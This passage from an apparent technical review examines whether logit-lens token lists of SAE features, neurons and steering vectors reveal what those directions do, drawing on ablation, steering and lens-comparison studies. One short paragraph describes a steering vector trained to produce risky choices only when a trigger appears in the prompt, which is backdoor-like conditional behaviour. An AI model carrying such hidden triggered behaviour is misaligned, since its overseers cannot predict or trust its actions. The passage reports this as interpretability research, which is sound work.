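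The best evidence that high kurtosis goes with meaning comes from neurons. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) compared "concept vectors", neuron output vectors that earlier work had tied to single concepts, with randomly chosen neurons from the same layers. The median concept vector had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. In a related OLMo model, kurtosis rose sharply early in training, so it is at least partly learned. But concept vectors already stood out for their readable token lists, so the comparison shows that kurtosis tracks readability, not that it tracks what a neuron does.

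High kurtosis can also come from meaningless tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues built a method that rotates a neuron's weight vector towards nearby directions with higher kurtosis, and they had to exclude glitch tokens from the calculation because their extreme row lengths would have pulled the search towards them. Even without glitch tokens, uneven row lengths raise the kurtosis of a random vector's scores. If row lengths vary by about 20% around their average, a random vector has an expected kurtosis of about 3.45. With equal row lengths and 50,257 independent tokens, the kurtosis would be about 3, and chance would typically move it by only 0.02. A kurtosis slightly above 3 is therefore not evidence that a token list is meaningful, and the relevant comparison is with the kurtosis of random vectors in the same model.

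### Testing for a known set of tokens

Token set enrichment analysis tests whether a group of tokens picked by the researcher, such as all tokens in capital letters, sits unusually high in a ranking of the whole vocabulary by logit weight. Bloom and Lin adapted it from genetics, where biologists test whether the genes involved in some process sit unusually high in a ranking of all genes, for example by their activity in cancer cells.

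The calculation goes down the ranking from the top and keeps a running sum, which rises at every token in the set and falls at every other token. In the simplest version, with a set of n tokens in a vocabulary of V, each rise is 1/n and each fall is 1/(V − n), so the sum ends at zero. The score is the sum's greatest distance from zero. Take a vocabulary of ten tokens and a set of two. If the two are in first and third place, the sum rises to 0.5, drops to 0.375, rises to 0.875 and then declines to zero, for a score of 0.875. If they are in fourth and eighth place, the sum's greatest distance from zero is 0.375.

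Bloom and Lin applied the test to the 5,000 most positively skewed features in the layer, about a fifth of the total. Their token sets included 1,691 tokens made of digits, 2,775 in all capitals, several classes of verb, and the 300 most common American names for boys and for girls. Feature 89 appears to raise all-capitals tokens in general, although the top of its list suggested a narrower theme, tokens of two capital letters that begin with a space. The enrichment score supported the broader reading, as did splitting the histogram by membership in the all-capitals set and the passages on which the feature is active.

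A researcher has to supply the token sets beforehand, so the test can only confirm or reject themes somebody has already thought of, and the results depend on how good the sets are. Feature 5382 correctly ranked "Viking", "Ring" and "String" low, although a part-of-speech tagger had labelled them as "-ing" verbs. Feature 18006 scored highly for both past participles and past-tense verbs because the two sets share tokens such as "pledged". Feature 2896 scored much higher for boys' names than for girls', but it isn't a feature for names. It also raises titles such as "Mr" and often fires on punctuation after "he" or "his".

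Bloom and Lin chose not to compute p-values, which would give the chance that a feature with no real connection to the set scores at least as high. They thought that level of rigour was premature, so they labelled the three highest-scoring features for each set without calling any result significant. This was reasonable for exploratory work, but readers can't tell how high a score must be to be unlikely by chance. Testing 5,000 features against five sets makes 25,000 tests, so a conventional 5% threshold would produce about 1,250 false positives.

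Shuffling the tokens and recomputing the score many times would give misleading p-values, because shuffling treats tokens as independent, and related tokens have related scores. For a set of 2,775 independent tokens, the average score would typically lie about 0.02 standard deviations from zero. If the tokens' scores have a correlation of just 0.1 with one another, beyond what they share with the rest of the vocabulary, the typical distance is 0.32, about 17 times as far. Random directions would then often pass the shuffling test. Drawing random directions and multiplying them by the same W_U avoids this, because it preserves the relations between tokens.

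### Scoring every feature without choosing sets

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) proposed a classifier that needs no token sets. They started with 23 candidate measures, many of them largely redundant, and kept three that overlapped only moderately.

The first measure is the average spelling similarity over all pairs of the top ten tokens. The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. The similarity is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the length of the longer string, so it ranges from 0 to 1. In lower case, "Trust" becomes "mistrust" with three insertions, so their similarity is 1 − 3/8, or 0.625.

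The second is the average cosine similarity between the same tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. This catches words that are related in the model even when their spelling differs, such as "ice" and "cold", which have a spelling similarity of 0.

The third, top-100 entropy, measures how concentrated the scores are. Applying a softmax to the 100 highest scores gives shares p_i, and the entropy is

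H = −Σ p_i · ln p_i

The entropy H of the 100 tokens' shares is 0 if one token has the whole share and ln 100, about 4.61, if all 100 have equal shares. e^H gives a rough effective number of tokens. Multiplying every score by two lowers the entropy without changing the order of the list, so the entropy depends on the decoder vector's length. Liu and Deng deal with this by passing the vector through the model's final normalisation first.

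A feature counts as "semantic" if it passes a cutoff on all three measures. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median for one layer about two-thirds of the way up the model, then used the same cutoffs in every layer. For Gemma 2 9B, the cutoffs are a spelling similarity of 0.195, a cosine of 0.332 and an entropy of 0.55 (an effective number of about 1.7 tokens). For Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine cutoff is only 0.092 and the entropy cutoff is 2.91 (about 18 tokens). The token list for one Gemma feature that passes includes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen", and the list for another includes "your" in several languages.

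On average across layers, 24.01% of features pass in Gemma 2 2B and 25.62% in Gemma 2 9B. In both models the pass rate is high in the first layers, drops through the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama 3.1 8B, it instead starts near zero and climbs to over 50% in the last layer.

### How much the pass rates mean

Setting the cutoffs at the median guarantees that half the features in the chosen layer pass each test, however good or bad they are. The share that pass all three depends on how strongly the measures are correlated. It would be 12.5% if they were independent and 50% if they ranked features identically. With rank correlations of around 0.6, typical of those Liu and Deng report, it would be roughly 28%. Half the features in an SAE of random directions would also pass each test if the cutoffs were set at that SAE's own medians. So a figure like 25% doesn't measure what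 fraction of features are meaningful.

Liu and Deng checked this dependence by moving the cutoffs. The average pass rate in Gemma 2 9B was 50.5% with the cutoffs at the 25th percentile and 10.0% with them at the 75th. The scores have no natural gap at which to place a cutoff. The ordering of layers by pass rate was much more stable, keeping a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the original ordering across that range. The U shape and the climb in Llama are therefore much better supported than any single percentage.

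They also asked another language model, Llama 3 70B, to judge whether a feature's top five tokens shared one coherent meaning. In each of eight layers per model, they gave it the token lists of 1,000 features that passed all three tests and 1,000 that failed all three, without labeling which were which. Its judgments matched the classifier's on about 92% of the lists. The mean Cohen's κ was 0.83, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

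This check left out the hard cases, because features that passed only one or two tests were never sent to the judge. If the measures have correlations of about 0.6, such features make up over 40% of the calibration layer, and many of them are probably readable. The classifier is best at finding lists of variants of one word. It may well reject a list of planet names because their spellings have little in common, even though the judge's instructions gave planets as an example of coherence.

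The judge also assesses only whether the tokens belong together, so a random direction that happened to promote a group of related tokens would get a "yes" too. Liu and Deng also ablated features, and passing features had larger effects on their top tokens than failing ones. The controls in that test were other features of the same SAE with decoder vectors of similar length.

None of this work includes a random-direction baseline for the measure itself. Bloom and Lin inspected features without one, and Avrahamy and colleagues compared concept vectors with random neurons, which are parts of the trained model and may well have meanings. If random directions passed Liu and Deng's tests as often as Marks's random vectors showed a visible theme, which he informally put at 20%, a pass rate of 24% would be very weak evidence that the features are meaningful. The rate for random directions is probably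 much lower, since a random vector would have to produce tokens with similar spellings as well as similar meanings. A researcher could easily check by drawing as many random vectors as the SAE has features, matching their lengths to the decoder vectors, computing the same three measures, and setting each cutoff at a level that only 1% of the random vectors reach. A stricter version would also match how unevenly the model's activations are spread across directions, as Korznikov and colleagues did for one of their baselines. Their results suggest that such controls matter for other tests too. In a test of causal editing, where researchers change a model's behaviour through its features, their random baselines scored 0.73 and the fully trained SAEs 0.72.

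### Tied embeddings and single-token features

The U shape in Gemma has an explanation that has little to do with output. Besides W_U, a model has an embedding matrix, which turns each input token into its starting vector. GPT-2 and Gemma 2 use the same matrix for both jobs, an arrangement called tied embeddings, while Llama 3.1 8B has two separate matrices.

In the first layers, the residual stream is still mostly the embedding of the current token. An SAE trained there will learn features for particular tokens, with decoder vectors that point roughly along those tokens' embeddings. In a model with tied embeddings, each token's embedding is also its row of W_U, so a feature that detects the input word "freezer" gets a token list headed by "freezer" and related words, as if it predicted "freezer" as the next word. With untied embeddings, an input embedding need not resemble any row of W_U,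 and an early feature's token list is likely to look like noise.

Liu and Deng tested this by making a second list for every feature, using the encoder vector and the embedding matrix to find the tokens that switch the feature on. In Gemma, the two kinds of list gave similar U shapes, as one would expect when the embedding and unembedding matrices are the same and a feature's encoder and decoder vectors are similar (their average cosine is about 0.8 in the 9B model). In Llama, many input-side lists passed in the first layers and hardly any after the first third of the model, which is roughly the mirror image of the output-side pattern. The entropy test for input-side lists is a weakness. For Gemma 2 9B, its cutoff is only 0.0002 below the maximum of ln 100, so it separates features by tiny differences between almost flat distributions.

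The contrast between Gemma and Llama fits the tied-embeddings explanation but does not prove it, because the two models' SAEs also come from different projects, were trained differently, and have different numbers of features. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* that such differences between SAE families can greatly affect what features look like, even for the same model.

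One study examined the simplest case, features that respond to one word and its variants. To qualify, a feature's second strongest activation had to be at most 70% of its strongest, and at least 60% of its top 20 activating tokens had to be forms of a single complete word. In the smallest GPT-2 model, 364 features met these conditions, 331 of them in the first layer. For 89% of such features, the top token under the logit lens was the token that activated them most, compared with 12% for other features. The average cosine between the decoder vector and that token's embedding was 0.67, compared with 0.39 for other features.

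Lists like these are far from chance. A cosine of 0.67 is far above the 0.15 or so expected for the nearest of 50,257 unrelated rows. But the lists mostly describe the input. When Cho and colleagues ablated single-token features in Gemma 2 2B, using the Gemma Scope SAEs, the logit of the feature's own token fell by an average of only 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Early ablations disturbed the layers that came next much more than late ones did. Features in the first layers seem to serve as signals to later layers about which word is present, so a reader who takes the list as a prediction of the next word will misunderstand them.

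Features that strictly match one word make up about 0.5% of features in Gemma 2 2B, too few to account for the left side of the U by themselves. The same reasoning should apply to looser input features, such as one that responds to several words for cold things, though Cho and colleagues did not study those. *Tokenized SAEs* reports that many features in a widely used set of SAEs for the smallest GPT-2 mainly reflect simple statistics of the input. Bloom and Lin, who used SAEs from the same set, could not tell how far the tied embedding was responsible for the token list of feature 18206, which consists of girls' names. That feature fires on "Carol", and on the "ole" of "Carole", which GPT-2 splits into two tokens.

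### What a feature with an unreadable list may be doing

A feature that fails all of these tests can still be useful, because a vector in the residual stream can do more than change output logits. For example, it can affect attention. Each attention head computes a query vector and a key vector at every position, and the match between one position's query and another's key determines how much information moves between them. A feature can change either vector without changing any token's logit much.

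Liu and Deng looked for such features by multiplying decoder vectors by the query and key matrices of the next layer, then simulating how each feature, as a query, would divide its attention among all the others. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention went to just ten features. By this definition, 54% of features in Gemma 2 9B are query specialists, 40% in Gemma 2 2B and 10% in Llama 3.1 8B. The definition is broad because a single head is enough to qualify. Still, ablating a query specialist typically changed the relevant head's attention pattern about 100 times as much as ablating another feature of similar size at the same position. In most layers of Gemma, features with unreadable lists also had somewhat higher attention scores than features with readable ones, although the two groups overlap a lot.

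A feature may also affect how confident the model is. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes "entropy neurons", which have large output vectors almost perpendicular to the rows of W_U. Such a vector barely changes any logit directly, so its token list is nearly meaningless. But it makes the residual stream vector longer, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number. This shrinks the gaps between logits and spreads the model's probability more evenly.

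A list can also be unreadable because it mixes several themes. If a direction combines ten unrelated themes of equal strength, its excess kurtosis is about a tenth of what a single theme would give, and the top tokens come from all ten. Avrahamy and colleagues used their rotation method to split neurons into such components. They then had the model turn a neuron's output vector into text, with and without one of its components. Removing a component made its top tokens 87% to 90% rarer in that text, whereas removing a different component made them 14% to 24% more common on average. Descriptions based on removing tokens from the top of the plain list and reading the next ones, without splitting the neuron, did no better than chance at explaining it in Gemma 2 2B.

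Finally, a feature may affect the model's output tokens only through later layers, which the logit lens leaves out. Lee and colleagues found features that are unreadable under the logit lens but yield coherent tokens once the calculation includes the effects of later layers. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) similarly reports that function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when added to its activations, can steer a model even where the logit lens does not bring up the right answer.

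## Does the list predict what the feature does to the output?

Even a token list that is far from chance can mislead about what the feature does when the model runs. The list describes only the feature's direct effect on the output, while the total effect also includes how later layers respond. The two effects can differ in size and even in sign, and only experiments can show how often they do.

### Ablating features with readable lists

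Liu and Deng tested features whose lists their classifier had marked as readable, 100 from each of eight layers in Gemma 2 9B and eight in Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature they took the passage that activates it most strongly on Neuronpedia and cut it off where the activation peaks, so that the feature is strongest where the model predicts the next token. They then set the activation to zero and recorded how much the logit of the list's top token changed.

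Liu and Deng looked for a control in the same layer for each readable feature, and found one for 51 to 99 of the 100 features, depending on the layer. A control had to fail all three of the classifier's tests, have a decoder vector of the same length to within 5%, and be active at the same position. They ablated the control separately and measured the effect on the same token, the one at the top of the readable feature's list.

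| Model and layer | Median logit change, readable feature | Median logit change, control | Pairs in which the readable feature had the larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

Across all 16 layers, the readable feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. The effects are large near the output, where a change of 7.13 alters the top token's odds against an unaffected token by a factor of about 1,250. So the top token of a readable list is usually one the feature influences.

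The experiment doesn't show whether the feature raises or lowers that token's logit, because Liu and Deng report only the size of each change. Ablating a feature that raises a logit by 2 changes it by −2, and ablating one that lowers it by 2 changes it by +2, but both count as 2. The figures would therefore be the same even if every list had the wrong sign, and the paper's appendix gives no signed values either. Wrong signs are unlikely at layer 40 of 42, where few layers remain to reverse the feature's direct effect, but the figures don't rule them out at layer 5.

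Cho and colleagues ablated single-token features, kept the sign of each change, and found an average fall of 0.02 in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B. Liu and Deng's median size at layer 5 is almost 70 times as large. Much of the gap probably comes from testing each feature on the passage that activates it most, and the models and features also differ. Signed changes can also average out to almost zero when large rises offset large falls, and a median of sizes would not show this.

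The controls may also exaggerate the contrast. Ablation removes a·d, so its size depends on the activation as well as on the length of d. Liu and Deng matched the lengths but not the activations, and they used passages where the readable feature peaks, while the control only had to be active there. Ablating a control hardly changed the prediction. The median KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, was at most 0.005 for controls, compared with 0.02 to 0.38 for readable features. Unreadable features may do less, or these controls may have been only weakly active. The test also can't show whether an unreadable feature's own top token is a poor guide to its effect, because nobody measured that token.

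### Steering with single features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* describes a test that amplifies a feature instead of removing it. The model receives the short prompt "In my experience,". At the feature's layer, the researchers raise its activation by ten times that of the most active feature there, then look at the top 20 tokens on the feature's list. If the best-placed of these tokens now has rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, and probability p, they compute

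P = (1 − r/V)·p

The feature's output score is P with steering minus P without it. Any token with a real chance of coming next ranks near the top, so the bracketed term is close to 1 and the score is roughly the rise in that token's probability. The score has a sign, unlike Liu and Deng's measure. The paper pairs it with an input score, the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on its list.

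A clean list doesn't show whether it predicts the output. One layer 8 feature has a list of five spellings of "primary", an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it after "She saw a" produced a sentence about a teacher at a moderate dose and "school" over and over at a high dose. The model continued as if the previous word were "primary". A layer 22 feature has a list of forms of "hair", an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced text about a girl whose hair was a mess, and at a higher dose just "hair" repeated.

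The researchers scored 100 random features per layer in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reverses in the last third, and both scores are low in between. About 60% of all features have an output score below 0.01, so for most features even a very large dose leaves every list token improbable. The prompt accounts for some of these failures, since a feature for closing brackets is unlikely to make one probable after "In my experience,".

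Selecting features by output score improves steering. In texts generated from 50 prompt beginnings, the average number of tokens from the feature's list rose from 0.5 or 0.6 per text with no selection to between 1.1 and 1.4 for features scoring at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random made no difference. Depth explains part of the gain, because features from the later layers alone averaged about 0.8.

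This test is partly circular, since it selects features that promote their list tokens and then counts list tokens. The paper therefore also used AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the steered text. On an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the average score at layer 20 rose from 0.293 for all features to 0.546 for those with an output score of at least 0.1. At layer 31 it rose from 0.387 to 0.470. The two- to threefold improvement reported in the paper is relative to AxBench's published SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Relative to the paper's own scores for all features, the gain is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in both cases, well above any SAE.

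### Descriptions from weights and from measured changes

If later layers often change what a feature does, measuring its effect on real text ought to describe it better than projecting its vector. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. To project the vector, they passed d through the final normalisation and W_U, then gave GPT-4o mini the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens to describe. To measure the effect, they ran the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, with and without the feature held at a high activation, and averaged each token's change in logit over all positions. GPT-4o mini then described the 20 tokens with the highest average changes and the 20 with the lowest. They also tested the conventional method, which describes the texts that activate the feature most.

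To grade a description, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think". They did the same with two random features, at strengths that shifted the next-token prediction by equal amounts. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of texts fitted the description, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 56.5% of the time with projected descriptions, 54.9% with measured ones and 49.2% with those based on activating text, each with an uncertainty of about two points either way.

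Projection therefore did about as well as measurement with much less compute, though neither did very well. Assuming the judge guessed whenever it didn't recognise the right texts, it recognised them for about 35% of features with projected descriptions and 24% with activation-based ones. These figures are averages over layers. Projected descriptions were worse in early layers and improved towards the end, as the results on output scores would suggest. Combining all three sources gave the best descriptions in every model, so each source contributes something the others miss.

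The experiment doesn't show whether a feature promotes or suppresses a concept either. The explaining model was given both ends of each ranking, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues state that they did not distinguish promoted concepts from suppressed ones. A good result shows only that the description has the right subject.

Another experiment illustrates how much of a list can relate to the inputs that activate a feature. The researchers took 1,850 Gemma features for which Neuronpedia had no activating text and tried to activate them with prompts built from their descriptions and from tokens at both ends of their lists. They succeeded with 62% of those in the residual stream but only 9% of those trained on feed-forward blocks. In 73% of the successes, a prompt with only the start-of-text marker and one listed token was enough.

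### Steering vectors

Many steering vectors come from comparing activations rather than from an SAE. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested whether the logit lens can be used to predict which of these will work. Each vector was the average residual stream on prompts with one target answer minus the average on the other prompts. Billa added it to the stream on prompts with a different answer and measured the rise in the target's probability. The predictor was the logit lens's accuracy at a given layer, which is the share of prompts where its top-ranked token is the correct answer.

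Across 24 groups of prompts, each with two possible answers and a matched format, the highest accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. Continents reached an accuracy of about 0.7 and steered strongly, whereas odd-or-even concepts mostly stayed below 0.05 and hardly steered. Steering also depended on the layer. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a "Paris" vector at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in Paris, while adding one at layer 13, the middle of the model, did nothing.

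Part of that correlation is a floor effect, because concepts that the lens cannot read at any layer also show no steering effect. Among concepts with a peak accuracy above 0.1, the correlation is about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B but still 0.84 to 0.93 in the Qwen and Llama models. The correlation also depended on carefully matched prompts. When Billa compared the steerability of five unmatched groups, such as arithmetic and geography, it was only 0.18.

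The predictor applies the lens to the model's whole state on each prompt, not to the steering vector, so it also isn't a token readout of the vector. When Billa projected the steering vector itself and took the target token's score, the correlation with the steering effect was 0.73 to 0.84 in three models. This score is the closest match to a feature's logit weight, and the correlation is still strong. The projection also explains why steering with a vector for odd and even numbers did nothing, since it ranked the target token "odd" 13,440th. A gender vector correctly pointed at "she", but steering added little because the model already gave "she" a probability of about 0.4.

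Nadaf's *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports the opposite case, in which the vector works but its token list doesn't show what it does. Nadaf built function vectors for 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or forming a past tense. Each was the average state after 15 worked examples minus the average state with no examples. In six models, function vectors for past tenses, plurals and English-to-Spanish translation could reach over 90% accuracy. But the top 50 tokens for these vectors were mostly fragments like "deo" and "aday". On average, at most 3.5% of them were correct answers to any item in the task.

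The two studies can be reconciled because their vectors do different things. Each of Billa's vectors pushes towards one particular answer, so a vector for "Paris" can have "Paris" at the top of its list. A function vector has to turn "France" into "Paris" and "Japan" into "Tokyo", so no fixed set of tokens describes its effect. It is closer to an instruction that later layers combine with the input.

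Nadaf's broader claim is that function vectors often work where the answer cannot be read from the unsteered model with the lens at any layer. This happened in 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, and the reverse happened in 3. In the most extreme case, steering at layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B produced the right capital 88% of the time, while the answer was among the lens's top ten tokens for at most 5.6% of prompts. But steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few generated tokens, whereas the lens measure required it to rank highly as the very next token. Even after steering, lens accuracy for capitals in that model stayed below 8%, including at the last layer, where the lens nearly matches the model's own prediction. This suggests that the answer often came a token or two late. For the task of giving a word's first letter, a correct letter can also turn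 up by accident inside another word. The unreadable lists are therefore firmer evidence than these 10 cases.

### Probes and trained vectors

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's internal states. Its weights are vectors, so researchers can apply the logit lens to them too. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, trained probes to identify which steps of a mathematical argument a model needs to reach the right answer. The probes were right at least 80% of the time, compared with at most 60% for a strong language model that judged the text. But applying the logit lens to the probe weights gave only "null findings".

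That is weak evidence against the lens, because this probe is a two-layer network whose input joins the states from every layer, so it has no single direction for W_U to project. We should also expect such failures more generally, because a probe is trained to separate two kinds of state, whether or not the direction it uses affects the output. In Billa's study, an ordinary linear probe classified concepts with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, including early layers where steering did nothing.

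Vectors trained directly to change behaviour are a harder case for the lens, since they certainly affect the output. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, the token lists of such vectors were readable for risky and safe behaviour but not for the other tasks. In one of those tasks, the model learned the distances between an unnamed city and known ones and then had to identify the city. In another, it learned examples of an unnamed function, such as 3x + 2, and had to describe it. On both tasks, the trained steering vectors still did as well as conventional fine-tuning or better.

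The vectors worked best at layer 22 for risk, 15 for the city of Tokyo and 2 for the function, so the unreadable vectors have more layers left to act through. Training the vector for one function several times with different random seeds also gave vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. Vectors this dissimilar have largely unrelated logit weights, yet they produce the same behaviour, so at most a few of their lists could describe it.

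### What later layers do to a feature's contribution

A later layer can partly cancel what a feature writes, or even reverse it. Take the earlier example with two entries in the residual stream, where d is (1, 0.5) and the logit weights are 2 for "tea", 1.5 for "coffee" and −1 for "Ohio". Suppose one feed-forward block remains, and it writes (−1.5, 0) in response to each unit of the feature. The net contribution is (−0.5, 0.5), which changes the logits by −1 for "tea", 0 for "coffee" and 0.5 for "Ohio", the reverse of the order in the list. *PatchLens* (2026), an interpretability tool for non-experts, similarly warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

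Later layers can also turn one token's direction into another's. With the "primary" feature, something after layer 8 uses the direction as evidence about the current word and produces the word that usually follows, so the list doesn't predict the next token even though it describes the vector accurately.

A readout covers only a feature's direct effect on the prediction at the position where the feature is active, but attention can also carry the feature's contribution to other positions. If a feature is active on a city's code name and the question comes twenty words later, the feature has no direct effect on the answer and can influence it only through attention. The same is true of the vectors for the city and function tasks, because the researchers added them only at the code name.

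A steering vector can also change which information attention collects. In the same study, the researchers trained a vector to produce risky choices only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Although they always added the same vector at the last token, the behaviour still depended on the trigger. The effect disappeared when they replaced the last token's attention queries with those of the unsteered model in every layer. They consider this preliminary evidence that the vector works by making the last token attend to the trigger. The token list for such a vector may be uninformative, since the content it brings in comes from elsewhere in the prompt.

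Lee and colleagues trained low-dimensional linear maps to predict how each later block responds to a feature. They concluded that each layer responds to features through its own small subspace, so two blocks can respond to the same feature in quite different ways. On this view, W_U also uses only part of the feature vector, and the logit lens describes only that part.

### Lenses that include the later layers

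Researchers have built several replacements for the logit lens that try to take later layers into account. The tuned lens, from 2023, was an answer to the models on which the plain lens fails. It trains a matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer, and decodes a state h as

W_U · norm(A·h + b)

where norm is the model's final normalisation. Training makes this output match the model's actual prediction. Adding α·d to the state shifts the vector inside the brackets by α·A·d, so the natural tuned readout of a feature is W_U·A·d, without the constant.

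The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it can use any pattern in the state that helps, even one the model itself never uses. It is therefore a better guide to what a state contains than to what the state causes. Billa's comparison on Gemma 2 2B fits this. The tuned lens found concepts two to five layers earlier than the plain lens, but the plain lens was usually better for choosing where to steer. For four of the five groups of prompts, it picked a layer with at least 99.7% of the best possible effect. The tuned lens picked the best layer for geography, where the plain lens failed, but the layers it picked for the other four groups gave 88%, 47%, 8% and −2% of the best possible effect.

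The tuned lens also did little for function vectors. Nadaf trained a simplified version, which rescales and shifts each entry of the state separately, and it recovered the answer in only 1 of the 14 unreadable cases that the paper lists for this check. The paper's main count has 10 such cases, and a small neural network recovered answers in 5 of them, even after Nadaf subtracted the score of an identical network trained on shuffled answers. So some of the missing information was present in a form that no single matrix can extract.

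The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaces guessing from correlations with an estimate of cause and effect. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. This one records how each entry of the final residual stream shifts when each entry of an earlier state shifts slightly. For layer ℓ, the lens uses the average

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

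where h_ℓ,t is the state at layer ℓ and position t, h_final,t′ is the final state at position t′, and the average E runs over 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. A state h then decodes as softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ·h)). The corresponding list for a feature ranks the entries of W_U·J_ℓ·d.

Because the lens includes later positions, it detects influence that travels through attention, and its lists show both the next word and words the model may say soon. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" inside the model, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. The researchers report that their main results held when they left out later positions or kept the attention patterns fixed.

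Derivatives describe small changes, so they may not predict the effects of large ones. Averaging can also hide effects whose sign varies by context. If a feature raises a token's logit by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average is zero and the token drops out of the list, even though the feature affects it every time. A positive score on this lens means that the feature promotes the token on average, but it may not do so on a given prompt. The lens also covers only concepts that fit in one token, and in roughly the first third of the model its lists are noisy and mostly unreadable.

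Query Lens, by Lee and colleagues, evaluates the later layers' responses on a particular reference input. This avoids the averaging problem, but the result depends on the input chosen. Query Lens also works backwards from the encoder vector to find which token would activate the feature most if it replaced the current one. It subtracts the current token's embedding from every other token's embedding and scales the differences to the same length, so that large embeddings don't rank higher just because of their size. This gives a separate list for the input side, which would help with features like the one for "primary", whose plain list mixes tokens that activate the feature with tokens it promotes.

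### Fitted lenses and their text

*MicroLens* (2026), a viewer for the residual stream, combines the plain lens with the Jacobian lens and lets users edit any state to check a reading. This check is useful because the readings of the tuned and Jacobian lenses depend on the text used to fit them.

He and colleagues found that their English and Chinese lenses disagreed about the same internal states, which they call corpus conditionality. Researchers have used lens readings to argue that multilingual models "think in English", but a lens fitted mostly on English could produce that result by itself.

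Sparse Readout Prism, the alternative from He and colleagues, splits a lens score into signed contributions, in logit units, from the shared directions they found among the rows of W_U. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", they broke down the gap between the logits of "bug" and "insect", and the largest contributions came from directions related to software defects. He and colleagues report that these directions were much more stable than the tokens. The same direction dominated under the English and the Chinese lens on 77 of 80 prompts. When they removed directions one at a time, the logit gaps shifted in proportion to the contributions.

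The method uses only W_U, so it cannot correct a lens that omits or misestimates the effect of the later layers. If a feature's direct contribution to "bug" is positive and a later block cancels it, the breakdown will still show a positive contribution from software defects. For a feature in the middle of a model, the surest check is still the ablation that Liu and Deng ran, keeping the sign of each change.

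## Which end of a direction is the positive one?

A token list can show which tokens a feature affects without showing whether the feature promotes or suppresses them. Projecting the feature's direction onto the vocabulary cannot determine this, because reversing the direction only flips the sign of each token's score.

### Reversing a direction reverses its list

Multiplication by W_U is linear, so

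W_U·(−d) = −(W_U·d)

Replacing d with −d changes the sign of every logit weight and reverses the ranking, so the ten highest tokens for −d are the ten lowest for d. The earlier toy direction d = (1, 0.5) had "tea" at the top and "Ohio" at the bottom, so −d has "Ohio" at the top.

The symmetry breaks if the calculation also adds a constant to each token's score, for example if a constant in the final normalisation adds 3 to the score for "coffee" on every input.

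| Token | d | −d | d, with the constant | −d, with the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| coffee | 1.5 | −1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Ohio | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

"Coffee" now tops both lists. GPT-2's bias β has this effect, and can bring common words towards the top of both lists. The other steps of the normalisation, which subtract the mean, divide by the spread and rescale each entry, don't cause this, because reversing their input only reverses their output. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 have no such constant, so in those models the reversal is exact even for researchers who normalise first, as Liu and Deng do.

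Reversing a direction leaves the standard deviation and kurtosis of its logit weights unchanged but flips the sign of their skewness. Calling a direction a "prediction" or "suppression" feature based on its skewness therefore makes sense only once its sign is settled. The way to settle the sign depends on how the researchers found the direction.

### Singular vectors and principal components

Some methods produce directions with no sign at all. The simplest case is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column vector u and a row vector v. Researchers sometimes edit a model by adding such a matrix to its weights. Reversing both vectors gives the same matrix:

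(1, 2)ᵀ (2, 1) = [2 1; 4 2] = (−1, −2)ᵀ (−2, −1)

Given an input x, this matrix returns u times the dot product of v and x. The input (1, 0) gives (2, 4), and the input (−1, 0) gives (−2, −4). With the toy unembedding rows, the first output raises "coffee" most and the second raises "Ohio" most. The output points along u for some inputs and along −u for others, and the token list for u alone doesn't show which kind of input is common.

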